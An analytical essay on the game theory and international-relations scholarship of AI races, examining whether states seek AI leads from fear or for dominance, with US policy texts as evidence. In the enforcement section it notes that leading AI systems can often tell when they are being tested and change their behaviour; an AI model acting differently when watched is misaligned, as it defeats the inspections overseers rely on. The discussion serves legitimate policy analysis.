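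An agreement to draw lots for a whole AI system might need enforcing for less time than an agreement to share one. Someone has to protect a guaranteed share for as long as the shared AI runs, whereas the loser of a draw stops being a threat once the winner's lead is decisive. But until then the loser is as strong as it was before the draw, and it knows that its chances are getting worse.

Changes in power of this kind are Powell's main explanation of why bargaining fails. A rising state would like to avoid war by promising to share its future gains, but its rival expects it to break the promise once it is strong enough. In the simplest version of his model, with very patient states, the declining state attacks if the rise in its rival's chance of victory, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives a war, exceeds the fraction that the war destroys. If a war destroys 20% of the prize,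 a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. An intelligence explosion could plausibly cause a shift that large. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that commitment problems contribute significantly to the risk of a pre-emptive war.

### When both sides expect to win

A draw can reproduce the odds of a contest only if the parties agree on those odds. If both people in Fearon's example are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and $100 isn't enough to give both of them that much. If each believes they have a 60% chance, each demands only $40, so an equal split still works. If each believes they have a 75% chance, each values the fight at $55 and refuses both the equal split and the even toss.

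Fearon argues that fully rational governments could disagree in this way only if they had different information, for example about their own weapons or plans. They could in principle share what they know, but each gains from appearing stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other. An AI developer may also be unable to prove how good its system is without helping its rival copy it.

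Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect such disagreements over AI. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but their measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. One side may also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already broken into its computers. Two countries could therefore go to war, each believing its chances were good.

Powell thinks that this kind of explanation works better for the start of a conflict than for a long one, because after a few years of fighting each side knows what the other can do. He also points to Britain in the 1930s, when British leaders made concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted, and war became more likely as their doubts faded. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. AI rivals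 might also compete harder as they learn more about each other. If they do, disagreement about the odds is probably not the reason.

### Winning now in order to win later

Winning may also bring benefits for many years. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that this can lead to war even if nobody is mistaken about anything. Two parties that settle share what is available today, but each gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. The rewards of winning compound if doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow as well.

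McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, tested this idea on 72 people in a Los Angeles laboratory. In each game, two players competed for 100 points a round. If both chose to split, each received 50 points minus a 30-point fee representing the cost of arms or lawyers, and the same terms applied in every later round. If either chose to flip, a random draw picked a winner. Flipping destroyed 30 points in the first round, but afterwards the winner received all 100 points every round with no fee, and the loser received nothing.

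With only one round, splitting was worth 20 points to each player and flipping was worth 5 on average. If each round had a 50% chance of leading to another, flipping was worth 55 and splitting 40. At a 75% chance, flipping was worth 155 and splitting 80. The players flipped significantly more often when the game might continue, and 39 of the 72 flipped more often at both the 50% and 75% settings than in the one-round games. Only three flipped every time, even in the one-round games. Most players therefore seem to have gambled for the future income rather than for the pleasure of taking everything. But they were mostly students and earned about $30 each, so the result is weak evidence about governments.

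In another version of the model, the parties choose how much to spend on arms. If half the prize survives a conflict, raising the weight that each party gives to the next period from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles its spending. A government that expects an AI lead to last for generations could therefore compete much harder than one that expects it to last a few years, even if both care equally little about rank.

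Long-lasting rewards explain why a party would refuse to share, but not why it would fight instead of drawing lots. In the game with a 50% chance of another round, drawing lots for permanent possession without destroying the 30 points would have been worth 70 points to each player, compared with 55 for flipping. The experiment didn't offer that option, and enemies often don't have it either, because a loser that keeps its army can come back. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the Allies fought on to crush Germany and Japan in the Second World War because they wanted to rule out even a remote chance of a comeback. A government with this aim may behave as if it wanted dominance for its own sake, when it only wants to stop paying for protection against its rival.

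### Victories that have to be earned

Fearon allows an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. A more relevant exception for AI may be parties that want to have earned their victory. A chess player would get little satisfaction from becoming world champion on a coin toss. Similarly, a company's founder may want to be the person who built the first AGI, and a government may want proof that its political system produces better science. Drawing lots could give them the AI but not the achievement, so Powell's argument doesn't cover them.

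This desire would have to be strong to make both sides prefer fighting to drawing lots. In the $100 example, each side would have to value an earned victory at more than $40 above an unearned one, because the fight costs it $20 and it wins only half the time. In the Tullock contest, the bonus for an earned victory would have to be larger than the prize itself. A bonus of e makes both parties spend more, so each nets (V + e)/4 on average, which exceeds the V/2 expected from drawing lots only if e is greater than V. A founder who wants the glory of winning may overlook that his rivals will also spend more to get it.

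Leaders may also find it hard to justify a draw to their own public. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870 over who should be king of Spain, the candidates could in theory have taken turns on the throne. Fearon notes that this would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. A president who lost the national AI programme on a coin toss would presumably find that hard to justify too. A president who refused the toss might still privately prefer it, so the refusal would not show that he or she wanted a contest.

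### A race that uses up safety

The contests described so far use up money or territory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models one in which the competitors give up safety. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, the result is a disaster for everyone.

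A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is more likely to win, but it also runs a greater risk in cases where it would have won anyway. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams. If that figure is above 1, they balance at total safety. The table uses the model's formulas with µ set to 1.

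| Probability of disaster | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no one's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Each team knows only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, while a leader that knows everyone's takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. The risk falls when differences in capability matter more (a higher µ), because skipping precautions then gains a team less. If µ is high enough and teams know only their own capability, adding teams reduces the risk,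 because a weak team becomes less likely to win.

Despite its name, enmity doesn't require hostility or a love of winning. A team that expects to get nothing if its rival wins has an enmity of 1, even if it wishes the rival well. A team that would live comfortably under its rival's AI but can't bear to come second may have the same enmity. Both skip the same precautions, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their safety records.

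Drawing lots would help both kinds of team. With two teams, an enmity of 1, µ at 1 and no information, each team has an even chance of winning and the winner's AI has an even chance of working, so the race is worth 0.25 to each. If they tossed a coin for the right to build the AI alone, the winner could take every precaution, and the toss would be worth 0.5 to each. The race halves the value of the prize, as the Tullock contest does. Ord's unpublished article *AI races* also includes randomising who drops out among the alternatives that would be better for all parties.

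Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. If their payoffs also apply above 1, two equally matched teams still prefer the toss until enmity passes 2. Above 2, a rival's success is worse than a disaster by more than the team's own success is better than one, so the team would rather race and risk destroying everything than accept an even chance of living under its rival.

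### When a pause is better than a race

In that model, a disaster is never worse than the worst possible victory by a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* removes this limit. It gives a state a payoff of 1 for winning safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely and −C for a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage and can't be more than 1, but C, the harm from a catastrophe, can be much larger. Each of two states chooses to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers.

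Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. By the model's formulas, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. That gain is enough to break a joint pause unless C is above about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, a state should pause only if C is above about 8.9. Between those values, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. If one state is well ahead, the leader can also end up pausing while the laggard races. A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If W is 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

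In this model, two equal states that both pause each keep an even chance of winning everything, rather than getting a share of it, but without the risk of catastrophe. The pause therefore works like drawing lots, and even a state that wants dominance prefers it to racing the other. A moratorium under which nobody ever built superintelligence would be much less attractive to that state.

A desire to win for its own sake can still lead a state to race instead of pausing. Suppose a catastrophe would be three times as bad for a state as the material benefits of victory would be good. This ratio is above the threshold of 1.6, so the state will pause if its rival does. If the state also values being first as much as all the material benefits, victory is worth twice as much to it, so the ratio falls to 1.5 and the state races. Self-interest therefore favours a moratorium for a state that loves winning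 only if it fears a catastrophe correspondingly more.

The paper argues that governments' estimates of C are rising. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper cites open letters, polls and safety summits, which are good evidence of concern but don't show how much risk a government would accept in exchange for victory, which is what C measures.

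*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. As *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* summarises it, a race would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI so much that rational states should prefer mutual restraint. The paper describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side most wants both to hold back, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each most wants to race while the other holds back.

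Which of the two describes a state depends on how much it values mutual restraint. Suppose mutual restraint leaves each side with half of everything, while a state that races alone either wins everything or causes a disaster that is no worse for it than losing. With linear returns, the state should hold back only if the risk of disaster is above 50%. With the logarithmic valuation from Forethought's example, half of everything is worth about 92% as much as the whole, so the state should hold back if the risk is above about 8%. A state that wants dominance and values half of everything at only a tenth of victory would race unless the risk were above 90%. If it thought a disaster worse than defeat, it would hold back at a lower risk.

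## Wanting a lead out of fear or for its own sake

A government that values having half of everything only a tenth as much as having all of it may want to win for its own sake, or it may expect that whoever holds the other half will later use it to take the rest. Political scientists have debated these two explanations for decades, mostly in relation to navies, colonies and trade deals. Several have shown that fear alone can produce much of what looks like a desire to be ahead for its own sake.

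### Safety for one state, danger for another

Jervis (1978) gave the classic account of that fear in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starting from Rousseau's stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they catch the stag and all eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter most wants a share of the stag, so none gains by cheating. But a hunter who suspects that someone else will run has to run too, and voicing his suspicion gives the others a reason to do the same.

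States face problems that the hunters don't. A government that is content with its position can't promise that its successors will be. A country that depends on foreign supplies may try to control the places they come from, which is part of why Japan expanded into China and South-East Asia. The security dilemma makes these problems worse, because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe.

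States rarely have a means of protection as harmless as bars on a house's windows. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do that could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, the British objected that it could only be a weapon against them. Jervis thinks they were right about the German fleet but often failed to see that their own navy threatened Germany.

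The dilemma is most acute for a state that would lose a great deal if it trusted a rival and the rival cheated. A state that could survive the mistake can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. One of Jervis's examples is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a big enough margin of safety to cope with a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. They disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second, and neither side had to care about winning for its own sake. People who argue today about whether AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage also disagree about the danger of coming second.

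Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, they would have spent a lot of money to no effect. The writer favoured building but never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, which, as Jervis points out, strongly biased the analysis. An argument for racing towards AI can go wrong in the same way if it compares winning, losing and a tie between racers but leaves out mutual restraint.

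### When attack looks easier than defence

The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending. A state must then spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and in a crisis it may do better to strike first than to wait. The dilemma also depends on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Forts can't be used to invade, so a country that builds mainly forts poses little threat to its neighbours. Tanks are more ambiguous because they can lead an invasion or help to stop one. Jervis combines these two conditions into four possible worlds.

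| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | A milder dilemma: peaceful states can often find policies that keep them all safe. Most periods of history resemble this. |
| **Defensive and offensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Aggressors give warning by what they buy. | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

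In 1914, most European leaders believed that a quick attack would win. Historians have asked whether Germany went to war to become a world power or to protect its existing position by supporting a weakening ally. Jervis finds the question somewhat misleading, because war looked like the best route to both. Trenches and machine guns soon proved the leaders wrong about a quick attack. Jervis writes that if the governments had known how strong the defence was, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

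In the top-left world, a frightened state and an ambitious one act the same way, so their conduct is poor evidence of what they want. In the bottom-right world, only the ambitious state buys offensive arms.

Much of what Rendall and colleagues report about AI would put it in the top left of the table. They cite warnings that AI could help attackers more than defenders, for instance by inventing new biological weapons. The speed of a possible intelligence explosion makes waiting look risky. Defensive AI is also hard to tell from offensive AI, since a data centre that trains a model to repair software flaws could also train one to exploit them. Some analysts want developers to concentrate on kinds of AI that favour defenders, which would move the world to the right of the table. Rendall and colleagues think more research is needed to find out whether this is feasible.

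Seeking a lead for the sake of safety can set off the same reaction. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use the time to make AI safe. That motive is purely protective, but to Beijing the plan would look much like a bid for domination, because China would have to trust an American monopoly for as long as it lasted. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China wouldn't attack first, and that such a monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States.

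Some writers doubt that China is racing at all. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But if enough Americans believe in the race, China may feel compelled to join it. China's response would then be evidence for American fears, even though those fears had largely caused it.

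Fear has had limited effects so far, partly because few leaders take superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments may dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive attack less likely. They also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They are less sure of this if the rival's systems were visibly improving themselves, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

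### Counting the other side's gains

A parallel debate concerns relative gains. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) argues that states without a government above them worry about their partners' gains as well as their own. If a deal brings a state V and its partner W, its value to the state in Grieco's formula is V − k(W − V), where k is the weight the state gives to the gap between the two gains. If k were above 1, the state would refuse a deal that brought it 1 and its partner 2. But it would always welcome an equal gain, and it would never pay a billion dollars to cost its rival a billion.

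Even a moderate k can remove the reason to cooperate in a stag hunt. Suppose each of two hunters values sharing the stag at 4, running alone at 3, both running at 2, and staying while the other runs at 1. A hunter who runs alone gets 3 while the other gets 1, a lead of 2, so the formula gives 3 + 2k. If k is above 0.5, running alone beats sharing the stag, and each hunter does best to run whatever the other does. In the same way, two powers that would otherwise have been happy to hold back could end up racing.

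Grieco describes states as "defensive positionalists", meaning they mainly want to stop others from gaining on them. His formula doesn't quite fit this description, because it also rewards a state for pulling ahead. A purely defensive state would dislike being behind but place no extra value on being ahead. Suppose such a state values its share of a shared AI at face value and subtracts k times any lead its rival has. An equal share is then worth 0.5 and a coin toss for the whole AI is worth 0.5 − k/2, so the state prefers to share whenever k is above zero. If k is 1, it prefers any guaranteed share above a third to the coin toss. A state with a stronger fear of falling behind would accept an even smaller share.

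Grieco also argues that k is higher towards a long-standing adversary than towards an ally, and higher if a state can easily turn its gains into power. We should therefore expect it to be high between the United States and China over advanced AI. The variation in k is a clue to motive, because a country that wanted first place for its own sake would presumably mind being behind an ally too.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that relative gains can seriously impede cooperation between two states but matter much less among several. Suppose a third state gets nothing from the deal that brings one state 1 and its partner 2. The first state falls 1 behind its partner but moves 1 ahead of the third state. If it cares about its average position, the two changes cancel out, and it accepts the deal at any k. It may also worry that if it refuses,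 its partner will make the deal with the third state instead. The argument is more reassuring about AI companies, several of which compete closely, than about a contest between two governments.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked why states care about relative gains. Theorists had generally explained the difference between cooperative and competitive states by assuming that they had different preferences. Powell instead varied the constraints they face, above all whether they might use force against each other. The states in his model want only absolute gains, but they behave as if they cared about relative gains when a partner could use its gains against them.

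For example, suppose two states hold 10 units each, and a deal would give one of them 1 more and the other 2 more. If the deal also gives the richer state more than about a 9% chance of conquering the poorer one and taking everything, the poorer one does better to refuse, because a 91% chance of keeping 11 units is worth only about 10. The poorer state doesn't envy its partner, and it would accept the deal if conquest were impossible. But an observer who saw only the refusal might conclude that the poorer state's k was above 1.

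Powell returned to the subject in a review essay, *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994). Miller, a political scientist, explains in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) that Powell thought scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. In his view, how much a state cares about relative gains depends on its security, so theorists should try to explain that concern instead of assuming it. Miller adds that the usual hope for cooperation rests on rivals meeting repeatedly, so that each can punish the other for cheating. That hope disappears if one rival can eliminate the other, and a decisive advantage in AI would have the same effect.

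Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated this in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco complained that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with a further proof that his main result didn't depend on them. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. This objection is sound, because Powell showed that fear is enough to make a state refuse a lopsided deal, but a state could also refuse one for other reasons.

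Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, pointed out that the arms states buy to deter each other are a cost of anarchy even if nobody fights. Frightened states would have another reason to accept a shared AI if it came with reliable protection, because they could spend less on arms.

### First place for its own sake

In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), the political scientist Randall Schweller objected that if all states wanted only security, and knew this about each other, none would have cause for alarm. Jervis would answer that they can't know this, and that even a peaceful rival may change its mind. But they would still be afraid that a rival is ambitious or will become so. The theory of the security dilemma therefore doesn't require every state to want only security, and it would make little sense if ambitious states never existed.

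In a later essay, Schweller used Hirsch's idea of positional goods to explain why great powers might compete even when they feel safe. He counted prestige and leadership among these goods.

In *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009), William Wohlforth drew on psychology and sociology to argue that people care about status for itself as well as for what it brings, and that this affects how states behave. He expects the fiercest competition between states of roughly equal strength, because it isn't clear which of them ranks higher. When one state is far ahead, the others may still want higher status but have less reason to compete for it.

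Splitting a shared AI evenly is the natural way to reassure two frightened powers, but Wohlforth would expect an even split to keep status rivals competing. A treaty that publicly recognised the two as equals might remove the ambiguity about their status, but it might also move the competition to whatever the treaty left out, such as whose scientists designed the system.

Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) argues that conflict is more likely when states are dissatisfied because they believe they have less standing than they deserve, compared with a limited group of peers. One of his cases is Germany before the First World War. The German fleet, which Jervis used as an example of the security dilemma, can therefore also be seen as a bid for recognition. The two explanations are compatible, since German trade was vulnerable to Britain and German leaders wanted a place among the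 world powers.

Status can also be useful, because a respected state may get its way without fighting and attract allies more easily. Proof that a government wants status would therefore not show that it wants status for its own sake. Wohlforth's psychological evidence also comes from individuals, and governments may not want what individuals want.

### Would a safe party still want the lead?

One way to separate the motives is to ask whether a party would still want to be first if its safety didn't depend on its rank. Jervis comes close to this test when he writes that peaceful states act like aggressors when expansion is the only route to security, although they would gladly give up the chance to expand in return for security guarantees. In 1799, for instance, the French government attacked because it saw no other way to protect its earlier gains. Its neighbours could have avoided war only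 by offering it another route to safety.

Something like this offer was made to Japan after the First World War.

Neither the United States nor Japan could defend its Pacific possessions without threatening the other's. In 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each gave up some ability to attack, and both became safer. A government that cared above all about rank would not have accepted the smaller navy. By 1930, Japan wanted a ratio of seven-tenths in heavy cruisers, and its spokesman said a lower ratio would let the Americans attack. A wish for higher standing could have led to the same demand, but American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters.

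Neville Chamberlain applied a version of the test in January 1939. When Mussolini told him that Hitler was arming for defence, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the extra weapons were for. He had good reason to ask, but Jervis warns that such inferences often go wrong because governments underestimate how threatening they look to others.

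For AI, the test would be to offer governments a shared system that enforces an even split, so that neither side can use its half to take the other's. A government that wants a lead only for protection should accept, while one that wants dominance should refuse because the guarantee also protects its rival. If half of the proceeds also matched what a leader would earn, a refusal would suggest that the government wants the lead for its own sake.

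Actual offers would come with doubtful guarantees, and a power that distrusts an offer can act as if it cared about rank. In Forethought's example, an equal share has a utility of 3.70 and a race at even odds has a utility of 2. Suppose a power doesn't care about rank but thinks its rival may break the deal and leave it with 1 unit, which has a utility of 0. It should refuse the share if it puts the risk of betrayal above about 46%. A power that trusts the deal completely would also refuse if it got a bonus of 3.5 from winning everything, because the race would then be worth 3.75 to it.

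Better enforcement would make the two powers behave differently. If the risk of betrayal fell from 50% to 10%, the share would be worth 3.33 to the frightened power, which would accept. The power that loves winning would still refuse, even at zero risk. An observer would therefore learn little about a power's motive from a single refusal, but could learn a good deal from its responses to a series of offers with stronger and stronger guarantees.

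Fear and the desire to be first can also add up. A power that places a bonus of only 1 on being first would accept a secure half, but it would refuse at a 32% risk of betrayal, compared with 46% without the bonus. Its desire to be first would make it quicker to act on its distrust, and it might honestly give distrust as its reason.

A mediator could reduce the problem by offering a choice between an enforced share and an enforced lottery. Both depend on someone keeping the terms, so distrust makes both less attractive. Under the same valuation, the frightened power would choose the share and the power with the bonus of 3.5 would choose the lottery. The comparison is imperfect because a share needs protection for longer than a lottery does.

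Governments may also disagree about what safety means. Jervis quotes a French spokesman who said in 1930 that security included the world's respect and the nation's grandeur. A government that thinks this way could sincerely say that it was still insecure even if its territory and income were guaranteed.

### Who would guarantee the split?

Forethought considers several ways to enforce a division between great powers. One is that the powers could grow in step, keeping their strengths in proportion so that each could punish small violations by the other. Cold War arms treaties worked roughly like this, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance. But this only works if each side can see what the other is doing and no single violation is decisive. If a state can secretly assemble the technology for a decisive advantage, its rival may have no chance to retaliate.

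Each side could instead bind itself by giving an AI system the authority to retaliate against violations even when leaders would rather not, or to damage its own side if that side broke the deal. This could let governments commit their successors, which Jervis thought impossible. But the rival has to verify what the system would do. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so passing an inspection would not prove how the system would act.

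The powers could also build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military force controlled by AI. An enforcer strong enough to restrain both would be an extremely valuable target, because whoever captured it would have the total control it was meant to prevent. Forethought replies that the two sides could in principle design the enforcer's AI to resist tampering and make its motives easy to check. If they can't, a fearful government has a good reason to refuse the plan.

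Timing is another obstacle. Forethought's case for sharing is strongest early on, when neither side knows who would win, but nobody will have tested the enforcement by then. A deal with an expiry date would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would also tempt both sides to race for a stronger position before the next negotiation. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, though it is more hopeful than not. It thinks leaders might reject even a workable system because it seemed too strange.

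Deterrence by sabotage would require less trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to disable its projects, by cyberattack or if necessary by force. If the threat worked, a frightened state would not need a lead, because it could stop anyone else from getting one. It would have to accept that others could do the same to its own projects, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences to keep both superpowers vulnerable. A state that wanted dominance would try to escape that vulnerability, but a frightened state might also protect its data centres if it doubted its rivals' restraint. Rendall and colleagues also report disagreement about whether cyberattacks could stop a determined state's programme.

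Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed a dread of living under the enemy that people could feel without taking pleasure in beating him.

A fearful government has a reason to help build the guarantees it doubts, because they could make it safe with less sacrifice than a race would require, while a government that wants dominance would benefit from keeping them weak. A government's record on inspections and verification research may therefore be better evidence of its motives than its answer to any one offer, although it may also keep inspectors out to protect secrets unrelated to AI.

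## What national-security documents say about being ahead in AI

A government that only wants to be safe should be able to say how large a lead would make it safe. Governments seldom give such a figure in official texts on AI, but in most of these texts they state what position they want and why. The position may be a high level of capability, a fixed lead, the largest possible lead or sole control. Two countries can both reach a high level of capability, so that aim is compatible with sharing, while sole control isn't. For the positions in between, compatibility depends largely on whether the government could accept parity, meaning a rival as capable as itself.

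### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. In the text of his speech released by the White House, he described the earlier policy as a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", and said that the strategic environment had since changed.

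Officials would treat chip export applications differently under the two policies. Under a sliding scale, they can approve an older generation of chips each time American firms release a new one. The rival keeps advancing but stays two generations behind, and the American firms keep the income from selling it older chips. If the aim is the largest possible lead, officials have a reason to withhold the older chips too.

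Sullivan was talking about export controls on foundational technologies, and his examples were advanced logic and memory chips, but people often quote his phrase as if it covered AI in general. The policy does affect AI, because developers need those chips in huge numbers. Still, he asked only for "leadership" in computing as a whole, including AI.

Most of his reasons were protective. He said that competitors were stealing American technology to use against the United States or their own people, and that one of them was determined to overtake the United States. But he also praised the sanctions that had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time. That may be defensive in aim, but it worsens the security dilemma.

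William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called this the most explicit statement so far of the shift in export policy. In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, he objected that Sullivan had ignored the cost to technology companies that depend on foreign sales, and that the controls could hurt the firms the United States relies on for future innovation. If he is right, the strictest controls would not produce the largest lead, because beyond some point the lost income would slow American firms more than the lack of chips slowed their rivals. Officials would then have a reason to limit the controls, but they would still want a larger lead if they could get it without hurting American firms.

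### Dominance as a means and as an end

President Trump moved from "leadership" to "dominance" in his first week back in office. Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Its stated purposes are national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing.

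Flourishing, security and competitiveness are all instrumental reasons to want to be ahead in AI, but they depend on rank to different degrees. Americans can flourish however well others are doing, so a shared AI could serve that goal fully. Security depends on what rivals can do and whether anything restrains them. Competitiveness is relative by definition, so one country can't become more competitive without others becoming less so.

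Trump's order gives a legal definition of AI but doesn't define dominance, and it uses "dominance" and "leadership" almost interchangeably. Its aim to "sustain" dominance suggests that the United States already had it. When Trump signed the order in January 2025, American companies led the field but had no control over Chinese developers. Three days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models. If this was already dominance, the word meant a clear lead rather than the power to control others. But the order also aims to "enhance" that dominance, and it sets no upper limit.

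A later Trump order, signed in December 2025 and directed mainly against state AI laws, treats dominance as an end, whereas the January order treated it as a means to other things. Its opening line, which appears in a listing of the White House's *US executive orders*, predicts that AI leadership will promote national and economic security "and dominance across many domains". This is a rare hint in an American policy text that dominance might be worth having for itself, but it is weak evidence because the phrase comes from a preamble and may simply refer to military strength.

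The most sweeping phrase is in Trump's epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), where he calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Taken literally, this rules out both parity and any challenge from a weaker rival. His reason is that competitors are racing to exploit technologies that could change the balance of power. The statement is about technology in general and is not one of the plan's recommendations.

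In the introduction to America's AI Action Plan, senior officials Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio write that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. If so, a slightly larger ecosystem would bring a much larger reward, which is an instrumental reason to want first place. But the plan also calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, which would hardly be necessary if size alone decided who set the standards.

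The officials also compare the AI race to the space race, which is an odd model for dominance because winning brought the United States prestige and useful technology but very little control over the Soviet Union. After the United States reached the Moon first in 1969, the Soviet Union remained a superpower, and in 1975 the two countries docked their spacecraft in orbit. A country that wanted another victory of that kind would have a rank preference, and it could be generous to the loser afterwards.

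*America's AI Action Plan* also calls for the United States "and its allies" to win, rather than for sole American control. Its web summary sets the goal of an enduring global alliance built on American systems, hardware and standards. Allies would have access as customers, but no vote and no guaranteed share of the proceeds. The plan also encourages open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, on the grounds that they could become global standards. A government that wanted a monopoly on AI would not encourage giving models away, so the aim seems closer to owning the system that everyone else uses.

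### Speed before alignment

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, adopted an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to speed up "America's Military AI Dominance". He doesn't define the phrase, but we can infer roughly what he wants from his targets. AI suppliers should be able to get their latest models to the troops within 30 days of public release. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects", on subjects such as drone swarms and AI agents for battle management, must show progress every month. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

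One heading, "AI Model Parity", refers to parity between the models that soldiers use and the newest ones on the market, not to a willingness to accept equality with China.

Hegseth wants a lead in using AI, not in inventing it. The 30-day target is absolute, since it doesn't depend on how fast the enemy moves. But he also wants updates to arrive faster than the enemy can adapt, which means the department must speed up whenever the enemy does. Two armies with the same instruction could keep accelerating indefinitely, even if both only wanted to survive.

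The strategy is best known for Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend, but he doesn't define the term or estimate either risk. He is writing about delivering software to military units, not about building a superintelligence before the United States knows how to control one. Even so, he puts speed ahead of a form of safety, which few officials have done in writing.

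Hegseth's reason is that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future". An officer who expects to face an enemy with better AI has a protective reason to accept unreliable tools. As with the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, Hegseth's willingness to skip precautions indicates how much he thinks is at stake, but not whether he fears a rival's victory or hates coming second.

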